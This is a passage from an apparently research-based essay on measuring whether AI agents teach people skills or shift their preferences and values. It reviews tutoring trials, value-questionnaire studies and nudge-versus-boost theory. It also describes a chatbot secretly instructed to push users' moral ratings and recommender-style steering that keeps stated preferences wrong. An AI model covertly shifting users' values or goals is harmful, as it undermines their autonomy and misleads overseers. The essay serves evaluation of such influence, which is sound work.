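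The researchers tried three interventions, comparing each with a control group. In the first, they displayed the relevant numbers beside each path without telling people to use them. In the second, they taught people a rule, with practice and feedback. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the score-so-far rule, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the regret rule. The percentages below are the share of answers that each rule predicts correctly, first in the control group and then in the intervention group.

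| Intervention | People per group | Score-so-far rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Teaching the rule, then testing in a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |

All the increases are statistically significant, but the two small decreases are not. However, the groups were small, and the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment from the analysis for poor understanding or inattention.

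The last row comes from a follow-up in which people learned a rule in the van game and then judged paths in a spaceship game with different scoring. The score-so-far rule carried over but the regret rule did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people who had learned the regret rule found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale). There was also less room to improve, because the control group's answers already fitted the regret rule 73% of the time.

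The researchers taught people the scoring and checked that they understood it, but didn't measure what people wanted afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether people's reward functions stayed fixed. If the interventions had simply taught people the scoring better, one group's answers should have fitted both rules best. Instead, in the three main experiments, each rule fitted best the group that the researchers had steered toward it, judged by how probable the rule made people's answers, not by the share it predicted correctly. For the regret rule in the question experiment, however, the difference from the control group was not significant. Even so, these results don't exclude a change in what people were aiming for.

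Two other details suggest that people were mostly following instructions. Those who learned the score-so-far rule in the van game gave answers that fitted it three-quarters of the time, but when asked how often they agreed with it, they averaged only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule. The teaching experiment also changed the final question for the score-so-far group to "which path has the highest score so far?" Someone can answer that arithmetic question correctly while preferring the other path.

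To show that the reward function stayed fixed, the researchers would need to compare the groups on something the intervention hadn't targeted. They could let everyone drive the van for real money, or ask the original neutral question a week later. If the people who learned the score-so-far rule still headed for the destination as often as the control group, only their answers would have changed. If they now chased coins and missed the destination, it would look as though their aims had changed too, or at least their idea of how to win. Even this test would cover only an easy case, because nobody starts the game with strong feelings about where the van should go.

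The wording of a question can change the preferences people report. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third rule, but answers moved significantly toward the regret rule instead. A tester who compares someone's preferences before and after they use an agent, but words the question differently the second time, may therefore find a shift that the agent didn't cause.

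### Finding out what one already liked

Someone tries olives for the first time at thirty and loves them. Their ranking of snacks has changed, but perhaps their taste hasn't, and they would have loved olives at twenty too. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model this kind of discovery. The enjoyment a person gets at time $t$ is

$$u_t=\alpha+\mathbf{x}_t'\boldsymbol\beta+\varepsilon_t$$

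where $\mathbf{x}_t$ lists how much of each good they had, $\boldsymbol\beta$ is how much they really like each one, $\alpha$ is a known starting level and $\varepsilon_t$ is luck. Their tastes $\boldsymbol\beta$ never change, but they don't know them and have to estimate them from experience. In the terms used here, a revised estimate is a change of belief, and like any belief it can be wrong.

A provider who chooses which items people consume together can affect those estimates. Suppose someone underrates a dip by 0.2, overrates the crisps by 0.2, and always gets equal amounts of both. On average the snack is as good as they expected, so they learn nothing. With slightly more dip, the snack is better than they expected, but they can't tell which food was responsible. Depending on what they have eaten before, they may raise their opinion of both, including the crisps they already overrated.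 They learn fastest when they eat each food on its own.

A provider can slow a person's learning about their own tastes without knowing what those tastes are. Della Lena and colleagues show that the most effective way to do this is to keep offering the goods that already dominate the person's past combinations. They connect this to recommender systems' tendency to favour what is already popular. An agent could therefore keep someone's stated preferences wrong for a long time without changing their tastes.

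One test is to assign people at random to different combinations of items, then let everyone try each item separately several times. If the combinations affected only people's estimates of how much they like each item, the groups should end up with the same average rankings. If the groups still differ after many separate tries, the combinations probably changed what people like. The test is imperfect because repeated tasting can also change what people like.

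The model assumes that tastes are fixed, so it can't show that they are. But it does show that someone with fixed tastes can give shifting and even inconsistent answers about what they like. Such answers alone therefore don't establish that people construct their preferences on the spot, though psychologists often treat them as evidence of this. They also don't establish that an agent has influenced someone's preferences, as an auditor might think.

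### Training that brings new values with it

Plenty of people hate coffee at fifteen and love it at thirty. Some have learned to taste more, and a blind tasting would show whether they can now tell one roast from another. Some were wrong about what they would like. Others could always taste what was in the cup and have come to enjoy it. An acquired taste often involves all three changes, and then the answer to several of the four questions is yes. A wine tutor who has both taught students a skill and changed what they like should be able to report both.

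The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a harder case in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and some change what they care about. Trying durian for the first time teaches people how it tastes but leaves most lives unchanged. Having a child can teach people what being a parent is like and also change what they care about. Paul argues that nobody can rationally choose such an experience based only on how much they expect to value it, because they can't know how much they will value it until they have had it.

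If Paul is right, the information test fails for these experiences because nobody can give the person the relevant facts beforehand and see what they choose. Afterwards they have the facts, but they may also have new values, and a tester cannot separate the effects of the two. A critic could reply that prospective parents can ask people who already have children. Those people can describe the sleepless nights and the costs, but they are less able to say what this particular person will come to care about, which is what the tester needs to know.

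Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value. For example, a student takes a music appreciation class because they want to love classical music, though so far it mostly bores them. They can't fully explain why it is worth loving until they love it. Callard thinks they can still be acting rationally, on reasons that anticipate the value they are trying to acquire. On this view, coming to value something can be a kind of learning that the learner directs.

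If an AI tutor succeeds in helping a student who wants to love Bach, it will change a final preference. It will probably also teach a skill, since the student will hear things in a fugue that they used to miss. A tester using the sorting procedure would correctly find both changes, but would find the same two in a student who only wanted to pass an exam and came out loving Bach. The students differ in what they wanted before the tutoring started, which is separate from whether they approve of the change, so the tester has to record their goals at the beginning.

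### The objection that there is no clean line

A tester can use the distinction without settling whether desires are a kind of belief. A sceptic could argue that they are, and that these mixed cases show the distinction doesn't hold up. If wanting tray A is just believing that tray A is good, the second and fourth questions are the same question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the distinction reply that only beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and that treating desires as beliefs conflicts with standard decision theory. The dispute is unresolved. But even if wanting tray A is a belief that it is good, it is not a belief about success rates, and telling the operator the success rate won't correct it.

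In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. On their account, only people's information, prices and income change. For example, someone who stopped wearing shoulder pads wore them only to look fashionable and still wants to look fashionable, but what counts as fashionable has changed. If every case worked like this, the answer to the fourth question would never be yes.

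It is good to look for such explanations before blaming an agent for changing what someone wants, but it is hard to believe that they cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that appetite changes with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones. A person who becomes hungry wants food more without having learned anything new about it. With enough ingenuity, someone can always invent a deeper preference that stayed the same, but only by crediting people with increasingly elaborate beliefs and wants that nobody has independently observed.

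The better reply to the sceptic is that many judgements don't need a sharp line. An operator who only ever wanted space, and learns which tray has it, has changed a belief. Suppose another operator knows that they can reach tray A nine times in ten and that a colleague is waiting there. If they no longer care after a month with the agent, their preference has changed. Both cases are clear even if people disagree about coffee.

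The reply has a limit, because an agent that works with someone for months may produce mostly mixed cases, and a company that wanted to avoid blame could call them all learning. Designers can reduce the problem by choosing actions whose effects are easier to tell apart. Software that exaggerates the arm's lag equally in every direction gives the operator no particular reason to favour one tray. If it exaggerates the lag only on the way to tray A, it teaches the same lesson but also makes tray A more tiresome to use, and a tester will have trouble separating the two effects.

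## Measuring gains in competence and shifts in values

To find out what a person has learned, a tester has to remove the agent, because the joint score doesn't separate the person's skill from the agent's help. An operator who lands nine objects in ten with the agent may be an expert, or may land only five in ten alone and rely on the agent for the other four.

It also helps to wait before testing, because people often do well right after practice and then forget. Changing the task helps too. An operator may have memorized the one push that reaches tray A without learning anything about the lag, and moving the tray thirty centimetres would expose this. Education researchers call the delayed test a retention test and the test on a changed task a transfer test.

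People also improve with practice alone, so the tester needs a comparison group that practises without the agent, and should assign people to groups at random. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) illustrates the problem with letting people choose. In an experiment with logic puzzles, people who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The help may have held them back, or weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for it.

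### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known trial in which aided and unaided results diverged dates from autumn 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, in which some classes used tutors built on GPT-4 and others had no AI. (A journal published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.) In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, then students worked on practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops.

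Classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat tool much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, whose instructions included the correct solutions and common mistakes and told it to give hints without revealing the answer. The scores below are out of 100. The score for each tool is the average in the classes without AI plus the tool's estimated effect.

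| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Ranking the three kinds of help by practice scores would put books and notes last, although students who used them did as well on the exam as any other group.

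GPT Base answered only about half of the practice problems correctly, so it might have harmed students by misleading them. Bastani and colleagues checked this by matching each exam problem to the practice problem it resembled. Where GPT Base made more logical errors, students did much worse in practice but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. It is more likely that students relied on the tool to solve problems for them, since their most common message to it was "What is the answer?"

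The exam came at the end of the same session, and its problems closely resembled the practice ones. The trial shows that students learned less that day, but it did not test retention or transfer.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27. They hadn't saved a significant amount of time either.

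The AI group scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on the quiz than the group without AI (p = 0.010). A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within a group, and dividing by it lets researchers compare tests with different scales. A gap this large puts the average person in the AI group below roughly three-quarters of the other group. The difference was largest on debugging questions, which makes sense because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

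Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Groups that asked it to explain things averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, while groups that left the coding or debugging to it averaged between 24% and 39%. But each group had only two to seven people, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

It is hard to ensure that people work without the agent. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, as did about 25% in the second. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, students' retention of material that AI could easily help with fell relative to other material on supervised tests. On unsupervised tests it appeared to rise, with the odds of a correct answer up by 85%, probably because students were using AI during the test.

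An unaided score can also fall because people stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but afterwards they did worse alone and gave up more readily. An operator who abandons tray A after two misses may be no worse at reaching it than before, so a tester should record how long people keep trying as well as how often they succeed.

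### Trials in which AI did teach

AI can also improve what people can do without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70% of those students used it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations (p = 0.021).

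A week later, the students took an unannounced second test. Those who had been allowed AI were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), although this gap could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). Graders also rated their new essays, written without AI on a different question about the same topic, 0.24 standard deviations higher. Graders had preferred this group's first essays too, but AI had written parts of some of them, so the new essays are better evidence of learning.

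Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the difference. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

As with the programmers, students who had AI explain things kept their advantage, while those who had it write for them did not. Incentives may partly explain why one trial found a loss and the other a gain. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time and awarded lottery tickets for correct test answers. In the Turkish school, practice problems counted toward students' grades, so copying answers helped their grades. But none of these trials varied the incentive on its own, and the tasks were very different.

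How much a tutor seems to teach depends on the test. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi tested 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or an AI whose messages a person checked before they were sent.

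| Help after a mistake | Correct on the same question again | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| AI tutor, checked by a person | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the repeated question, both kinds of tutoring beat the hint by more than 25 points. On the next topic, the advantage shrank to between 4.5 and 10 points. The AI's lead over human tutors on that topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. Tutors changed about a quarter of the AI's messages, so the result reflects the combined work of the AI and the tutors.

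Longer trials have found smaller gains. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues followed 770 students at ten Taipei high schools through a five-month programming course in 2025. Every student had the same AI tutor, but for half of them an algorithm also chose the difficulty of the next problem, based on estimates of how much they had mastered and how fast they learned. Those students did 0.15 standard deviations better on a written exam taken without devices. Since both groups had the tutor, the difference comes entirely from the choice of problems. *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, compared students with and without access to an AI tutor that was set up to coach rather than give answers. It found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

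### What a value questionnaire measures

Measuring a change in what people want takes different tools. A tester can check a narrow preference by offering the operator a choice of trays, but an assistant that discusses jobs, money and family with someone could change what they care about in all these areas. Psychologists call such general priorities values. Values resemble final preferences but apply across many situations.

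A common way to measure them is a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 short descriptions of people and what matters to them, and respondents rate each one from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The answers cover 19 values, most of which fall into four groups:

- Openness to Change ($OC$), such as independence and new experiences
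- Self-Enhancement ($SE$), such as achievement and power
- Conservation ($CO$), such as security and tradition
- Self-Transcendence ($ST$), such as caring for others

The first two concern a person's own interests and the last two their relations with others. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, combined them into a single score for personal focus:

$$\text{personal focus}=\frac{4\,OC+3\,SE}{7}-\frac{5\,CO+5\,ST}{10}$$

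The weights reflect how many descriptions each group has in the short forms. Someone who averages 4.5, 4.0, 4.2 and 5.0 on the four groups scores about −0.3, slightly on the social side. Rating every description one point higher would not change their score, because it measures what matters more to them, not how generously they rate.

People who take the same questionnaire repeatedly remember their answers and may try to be consistent. Rahman and colleagues therefore split the 57 descriptions into three parallel forms of 19, each with one description per value. They first gave all three forms to a separate group of 100 people. Each form's scores correlated closely with those from the full questionnaire (0.88 to 0.97), and the average differences between forms were within half a point.

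Half a point is still a large difference in this experiment. On two of the four groups of values, the forms differed by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the effect the experiment found. If everyone had filled in one form before talking to the AI and another afterwards, a difference between the forms could have been mistaken for a change in values. The researchers avoided this by varying the order of the forms and adjusting for the form in their analysis.

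### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

In the main experiment, 200 American adults each read three real dilemmas from people seeking advice. One person, for example, had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in one version of the questionnaire. They worked without AI on the first and third dilemmas.

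On the second, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 people each). The researchers had instructed each model to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything, promote any values or settle the dilemma. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed text setting out considerations already in the dilemma. The researchers had compiled it from the same three models' output and showed it in the same chat window, but participants could not reply. Both groups therefore read AI-written text about the same dilemma, but only the first group had a conversation.

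The measured effect is the change in one group minus the change in the control group:

$$\tau_{c,p}=(\mu_{c,p}-\mu_{c,1})-(\mu_{\text{control},p}-\mu_{\text{control},1})$$

Here $\mu_{c,p}$ is the average personal focus of group $c$ after dilemma $p$. Right after the conversation, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. These effects of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations are all statistically significant. Most of the change came from people putting more weight on Self-Enhancement, which includes success. Their ratings of Self-Transcendence, which includes caring about others, hardly fell.

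By the end of the third dilemma, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was significant. The scores of people who had talked to an AI had fallen back by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The control group had moved another 0.11 points toward personal focus, which accounted for about a third of the narrowing. Without a control group, the researchers might have mistaken the effect of answering three rounds of questions for a lasting effect of AI.

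The shift may have receded because it wore off in the few minutes the next task took, or because it was tied to the dilemma people had discussed and the last questionnaire followed a different one. Distinguishing these explanations would require some participants to return to the second dilemma after a delay.

The cause of the original shift is also uncertain. People who talked with an AI spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the text, and the extra thinking time might have had some effect without any AI. The researchers measured what participants said mattered to them, but didn't score whether their advice to the person with the job offer became more self-interested.

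### Why asking people about influence isn't enough

Participants who talked with an AI rated it on seven measures, including the quality of its answers, how likeable it was and how far they trusted it. Together, these ratings explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far participants' values shifted, which was not statistically significant. A company that surveyed these users would have found them satisfied with all three systems, but it would not have detected the shift in their values.

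However, Rahman and colleagues never asked people whether they felt influenced, and some might have said yes. The result counts against using satisfaction as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that people fail to notice influence.

People misjudge how much they have learned. In the Turkish trial, students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had, and students who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they hadn't. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite mistake in students with access to AI, who learned more than other students but rated their own knowledge no higher.

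Self-reports can still be useful, and the value questionnaire is one. It asks people what matters to them now, which they are in a good position to know, and leaves the comparison to the researchers. Asking "Did the AI change you?" requires people to remember what they valued before, notice the difference and work out the cause. Even reports of current values can be unreliable, since seeing a recommendation can change the rating someone gives.

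### Five minutes with a chatbot that wants to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found effects that seemed to last much longer. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, they chatted with a bot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the researchers had secretly instructed the bot to make the person more lenient if their rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below. For the other four, the bot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

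| What the bot was doing | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Arguing for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatting about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people give them again, even if no one has argued with them, an effect called regression to the mean. The bot always pushed toward the middle, so persuasion would look the same as this effect. The control row doesn't distinguish the two, because it averages high and low ratings whose shifts largely cancel out.

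Teng and colleagues address this by comparing acts with similar starting ratings. Right after the chat, only the ratings that the bot had argued about had changed, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the control condition also fell significantly, while those the bot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings had narrowed, and the comparison doesn't show how much of it remained. The claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks has even less support.

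It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. When arguing for leniency, the bot raised mitigating factors such as pressure on the person or facts they might not have known. Someone who decides that the manager may have had little choice has changed a belief about the manager, but may still disapprove of nepotism as much as before. Participants also rated the same eight acts each time, so they could have remembered the arguments about each one. Asking about an act the bot had never discussed would have been a better test, because values should carry over to new cases, just as skills should carry over to new tasks.

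Participants liked the persuasive bot about as much as the other one and found it no more convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the influence, but people can notice that a bot is arguing with them and still like it.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why one effect faded within minutes and the other may have lasted. Rahman and colleagues studied general priorities after a conversation with no set direction, while Teng and colleagues studied judgments of particular acts after deliberate persuasion. Short conversations seem able to shift both, and how much a brief shift matters depends partly on what the person decides before it fades.

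### A plan for the tray operator

For the agent that shares control of the robot arm, one workable plan measures skill and goal separately in five steps.

1. Before the first session, ask operators which tray they are aiming for and why, then take both measurements described below. Most want tray A because a colleague is waiting there.
2. Assign operators at random to practise with the agent or to practise alone for the same number of hours.
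3. Measure the goal two weeks after the last session. Give operators the true facts about each tray, then let them decide where ten objects will go, with delivery guaranteed. Include a new case, such as a different workstation where the same colleague is waiting. Use differently worded versions of the questions each time and vary their order.
4. Then measure skill. Disconnect the agent, tell operators which tray to use, and pay them for each success. Test trays A and C, then a tray in a position that nobody has practised. Record how long people keep trying.
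5. For each measure, subtract the change among operators who practised alone from the change among those who had the agent.

The later steps measure the goal before skill because forty pushes toward tray C might themselves affect how operators feel about that tray. Also repeating both measurements right after the last session would show whether an early change had faded.

Suppose operators' unaided success at tray A rises from five in ten to eight with the agent, and from five to six with practice alone. The agent has taught them enough to add two successes in ten. Suppose also that operators who had the agent used to send nine guaranteed deliveries in ten to tray A and now send five, while the others still send nine. The agent has then also shifted its operators' preferences, moving four deliveries in ten away from their original goal.

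| Unaided success, relative to practice alone | Guaranteed deliveries to tray A, relative to practice alone | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Higher, including at the new tray | Unchanged | Taught |
| Unchanged | Fewer | Shifted the goal |
| Higher, including at the new tray | Fewer | Both |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither, however good the joint score was |
| Lower | Unchanged | Neither, and it left operators less skilled |

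If the partner's success rises only at tray C, the agent has taught a narrow skill. It may also have made tray C more attractive by making it easier, so the tester should check especially closely whether the partner's goal has shifted.

To show that values are unchanged, the tester should decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, then check that the result rules out a shift that large. A result that is not statistically significant isn't enough, since a small study can miss a large shift. Ruling out small shifts takes many operators. As a rule of thumb, a study needs about $16/d^2$ people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, which is 64 per group for an effect of 0.5 and 400 for an effect of 0.2.

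Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The bot in Hong Kong made some judgements stricter and others more lenient, so the average shift could have been near zero. An agent that steers each operator toward whichever tray is easier that day might move as many people from C to A as from A to C. The tester should therefore also count how many operators switched from the tray they named at the start, and compare that number with the same count for operators who practised alone.

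## Testing whether the change can be undone

Suppose operators who have worked with the agent now send five guaranteed deliveries in ten to tray A, where they used to send nine. How much that matters depends partly on whether they can get back to where they were. People mean at least three things when they call a change like this reversible:

- The change fades once the agent stops influencing the person.
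- The person can undo it at will, by deciding to go back.
- There is a way back to the earlier state, even if it takes time, effort or help.

A change can be reversible in one of these senses and not in another.

| What happens to the operator | Does it fade? | Can they undo it at will? | Is there a way back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't shake their liking for tray C while the agent is running, but it goes within a week of switching the agent off | Yes | No | Yes |
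| They still favour tray C after three months, but have no trouble returning to tray A once they decide to | No | Yes | Yes |
| They wish they didn't favour tray C, and recover their old preference only after two weeks of working at tray A | No | No | Yes |
| They wish they didn't favour tray C, and nothing anyone tries makes a difference | No | No | None found |

Testing can show that particular attempts to undo a change failed, but not that every possible attempt would fail. Learning a skill is also only partly reversible. An operator who has learned about the arm's lag can ignore it whenever they like, but can't choose to forget it.

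### Nudges and boosts

Behavioural scientists have turned fading into a practical test. In *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions*, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2019) restate a distinction from their 2017 article between two ways of influencing people without force or money. Nudges steer behaviour by changing the setting in which people choose. For example, the savings plan Save More Tomorrow puts part of each future pay rise into employees' pensions unless they opt out, which most never get round to doing. Boosts build people's competence to make better choices for themselves.

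Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, illustrate a boost with a medical problem. One in ten walk-in patients at a clinic has sepsis. Certain symptoms appear in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. How likely is it that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis? It helps to imagine 100 patients. Eight of the ten with sepsis have the symptoms, and so do nine of the other 90, so the answer is 8 in 17, or 47%. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite an experiment in which a computer tutorial taught people to convert percentages into counts like these, and their performance had not dropped fifteen weeks later.

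To tell nudges from boosts, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose removing the intervention and keeping everything else the same. If behaviour goes back to what it was, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost. Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Selecting Behavioural Policies*, give models that explain why. In simplified notation:

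$$B_{\text{nudge}}=h(E),\qquad B_{\text{boost}}=h(R,E)$$

Let $B$ be what the person does, $E$ the environment they choose in, and $R$ their repertoire of rules of thumb. A nudge changes $E$, so restoring $E$ should restore the behaviour, whereas a boost changes $R$, which people keep when their environment changes.

The criterion applies only to boosts meant to last, since a leaflet that clearly explains one medical test may not help anyone understand the next. It also applies only when the behaviour fits the person's values. Someone who disapproves of gambling will not play blackjack even if they have learned how.

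Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also use "reversible" to mean that a nudge must leave people free to act otherwise. An intervention can be reversible in one sense but less so in the other. Automatic enrolment may stop affecting new employees the day a company abolishes it, but while it lasts, inertia keeps people from opting out. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff acknowledge that defaults may not be easy to reverse because of this inertia.

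*Improving hand hygiene in hospitals* (van Roekel, Grimmelikhuijsen and Reinhard, 2022) provides some experimental support for the criterion. The study compared a nudge and a boost in three hospital wards over four weeks. The nudge had a stronger effect at first, but the boost's effect persisted in the week after the researchers removed it. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Building the Behavior Change Toolkit*, staff in the boosted ward followed the hygiene rules 77% of the time, then 80% after the removal, compared with 55% to 61% in the control ward. But a week is short, and with only three wards, other differences between them could explain part of the result. The boost also came with a flyer of facts about hospital infections, so staff may have gained a belief rather than a skill.

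### Why persistence doesn't separate teaching from goal-shifting

Designers want skills to last, since an operator who forgets about the lag within a week hasn't learned much. But if the agent has turned the operator away from tray A, a longer-lasting change does more harm to the operator's original goal. *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) lists effects that don't persist among the drawbacks of interventions that fail to promote people's agency, but this operator would be better off if the effect faded.

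The removal test doesn't distinguish a new skill from a changed preference. Neither formula above has a symbol for what the person wants, and a lasting change in what they want survives removal just as a skill does. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede something close to this when they say that a nudge that acts on someone repeatedly and leaves behind a routine "turns into a boost". By that rule, an agent that pulled an operator toward tray C until the operator reached for it automatically would have boosted them, although they can't do anything new.

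Some nudges also take years to wear off. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* examines a programme that mailed more than six million households reports comparing their energy use with that of others. When the reports stopped after two years, the savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. At that rate, a tester who checked a month after the last report would find the effect only 1% or 2% smaller and might well call the reports a boost. At first, households saved energy after each report and then backslid, but these swings became smaller over time. Withdrawing an agent after one week of use may therefore reveal little about what would happen if it were withdrawn after two years.

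A change can also last because it is in the person's surroundings rather than in the person. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) used data from 38 field experiments on a common energy-saving nudge. They compared treated and untreated homes after the first resident had moved out, which ended the treatment. Half of the energy reduction stayed with the home, which fits the idea that residents had installed more efficient technology. Similarly, an operator might keep using tray C because the agent left the camera pointing at it.

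### A better test

A more useful question is whether the person can leave the change unused. In a simple model, people choose whichever of their available options they want most:

$$o^*=\arg\max_{o\in O}v(o)$$

$O$ is the set of things the person can do, and $v(o)$ is how much they want option $o$. Teaching adds options to $O$. The person's best option, judged by their own $v$, can't get worse, because they can ignore the new ones. Shifting a preference changes $v$, so the person may choose something they would once have considered bad.

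Suppose an object in tray A is worth 1 to the operator and an object in tray C is worth 0.2. Alone, the operator gets half their objects into tray A, so each attempt is worth 0.5 on average. If they learn about the lag and their success rate rises to 90%, each attempt is worth 0.9. If the agent instead gets them to prefer tray C, where they succeed 90% of the time, each attempt is worth 0.18 by their original values.

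The tester can change what the person has reason to do, for example by moving the waiting colleague from tray A to tray B. An operator who understands the lag will use that knowledge to reach tray B, and can also push the way they did on their first morning if asked. But an operator who has come to want tray C for its own sake will keep choosing it wherever the colleague stands. Herzog and Hertwig similarly describe boosts as leaving individuals to decide whether and how far to use what they have learned.

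This test works better than persistence, but it can mistake a habit for a preference. Someone whose office has moved may still drive toward the old building without wanting to go there. An operator may also reach for tray C out of habit, and a tester watching only the arm would think they preferred it. Asking the operator to stop and name a tray before moving each object should expose the habit. If they say tray A and then go there, their preference hasn't changed.

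People also can't leave every skill unused. Nobody who reads English can look at an English road sign and see only shapes. Someone who learns to tune a guitar may stop enjoying a friend's slightly flat one, and they can't decide to enjoy it again while keeping the skill. The simple model fails here because learning has changed $v$ as well as $O$. A tutor who can foresee the loss should mention it before the lessons start.

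People can also drop some tastes. Plenty of people have given up sugar in their tea and found after a few weeks that sweet tea tasted unpleasant. They couldn't switch the old taste off at will, but they could lose it by going without sugar. So being able to undo a change doesn't make it a skill.

Other tastes make people less likely to try to reverse them. Herzog and Hertwig discuss evidence that regularly eating food high in fat and sugar reduces people's preference for low-fat food and strengthens the brain's response to rich food. These people can still buy low-fat yogurt, but they want it less. This is a general problem with asking whether people can undo a preference shift "if they choose", because the shift may have changed what they choose. An operator may be able to return to tray A but never do so because they no longer see a reason to.

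### Does the distinction settle what is permissible?

In *Nudge Versus Boost*, Sims and Müller (2018) argue that no non-circular way of distinguishing boosts from nudges lets us infer that an intervention is permissible because it is a boost. They consider two ways of drawing the distinction, one based on typical examples and the other on causal mechanisms.

Sorting influences by their resemblance to examples can be circular. Suppose we sort them by whether they resemble a maths lesson or a pension default. Software that exaggerates the lag only on the way to tray A resembles both, since it teaches something true and makes tray A tiresome. We then have to decide which resemblance matters. If we decide by asking whether the software respects the operator's agency, we have already made the moral judgement that the label was supposed to support.

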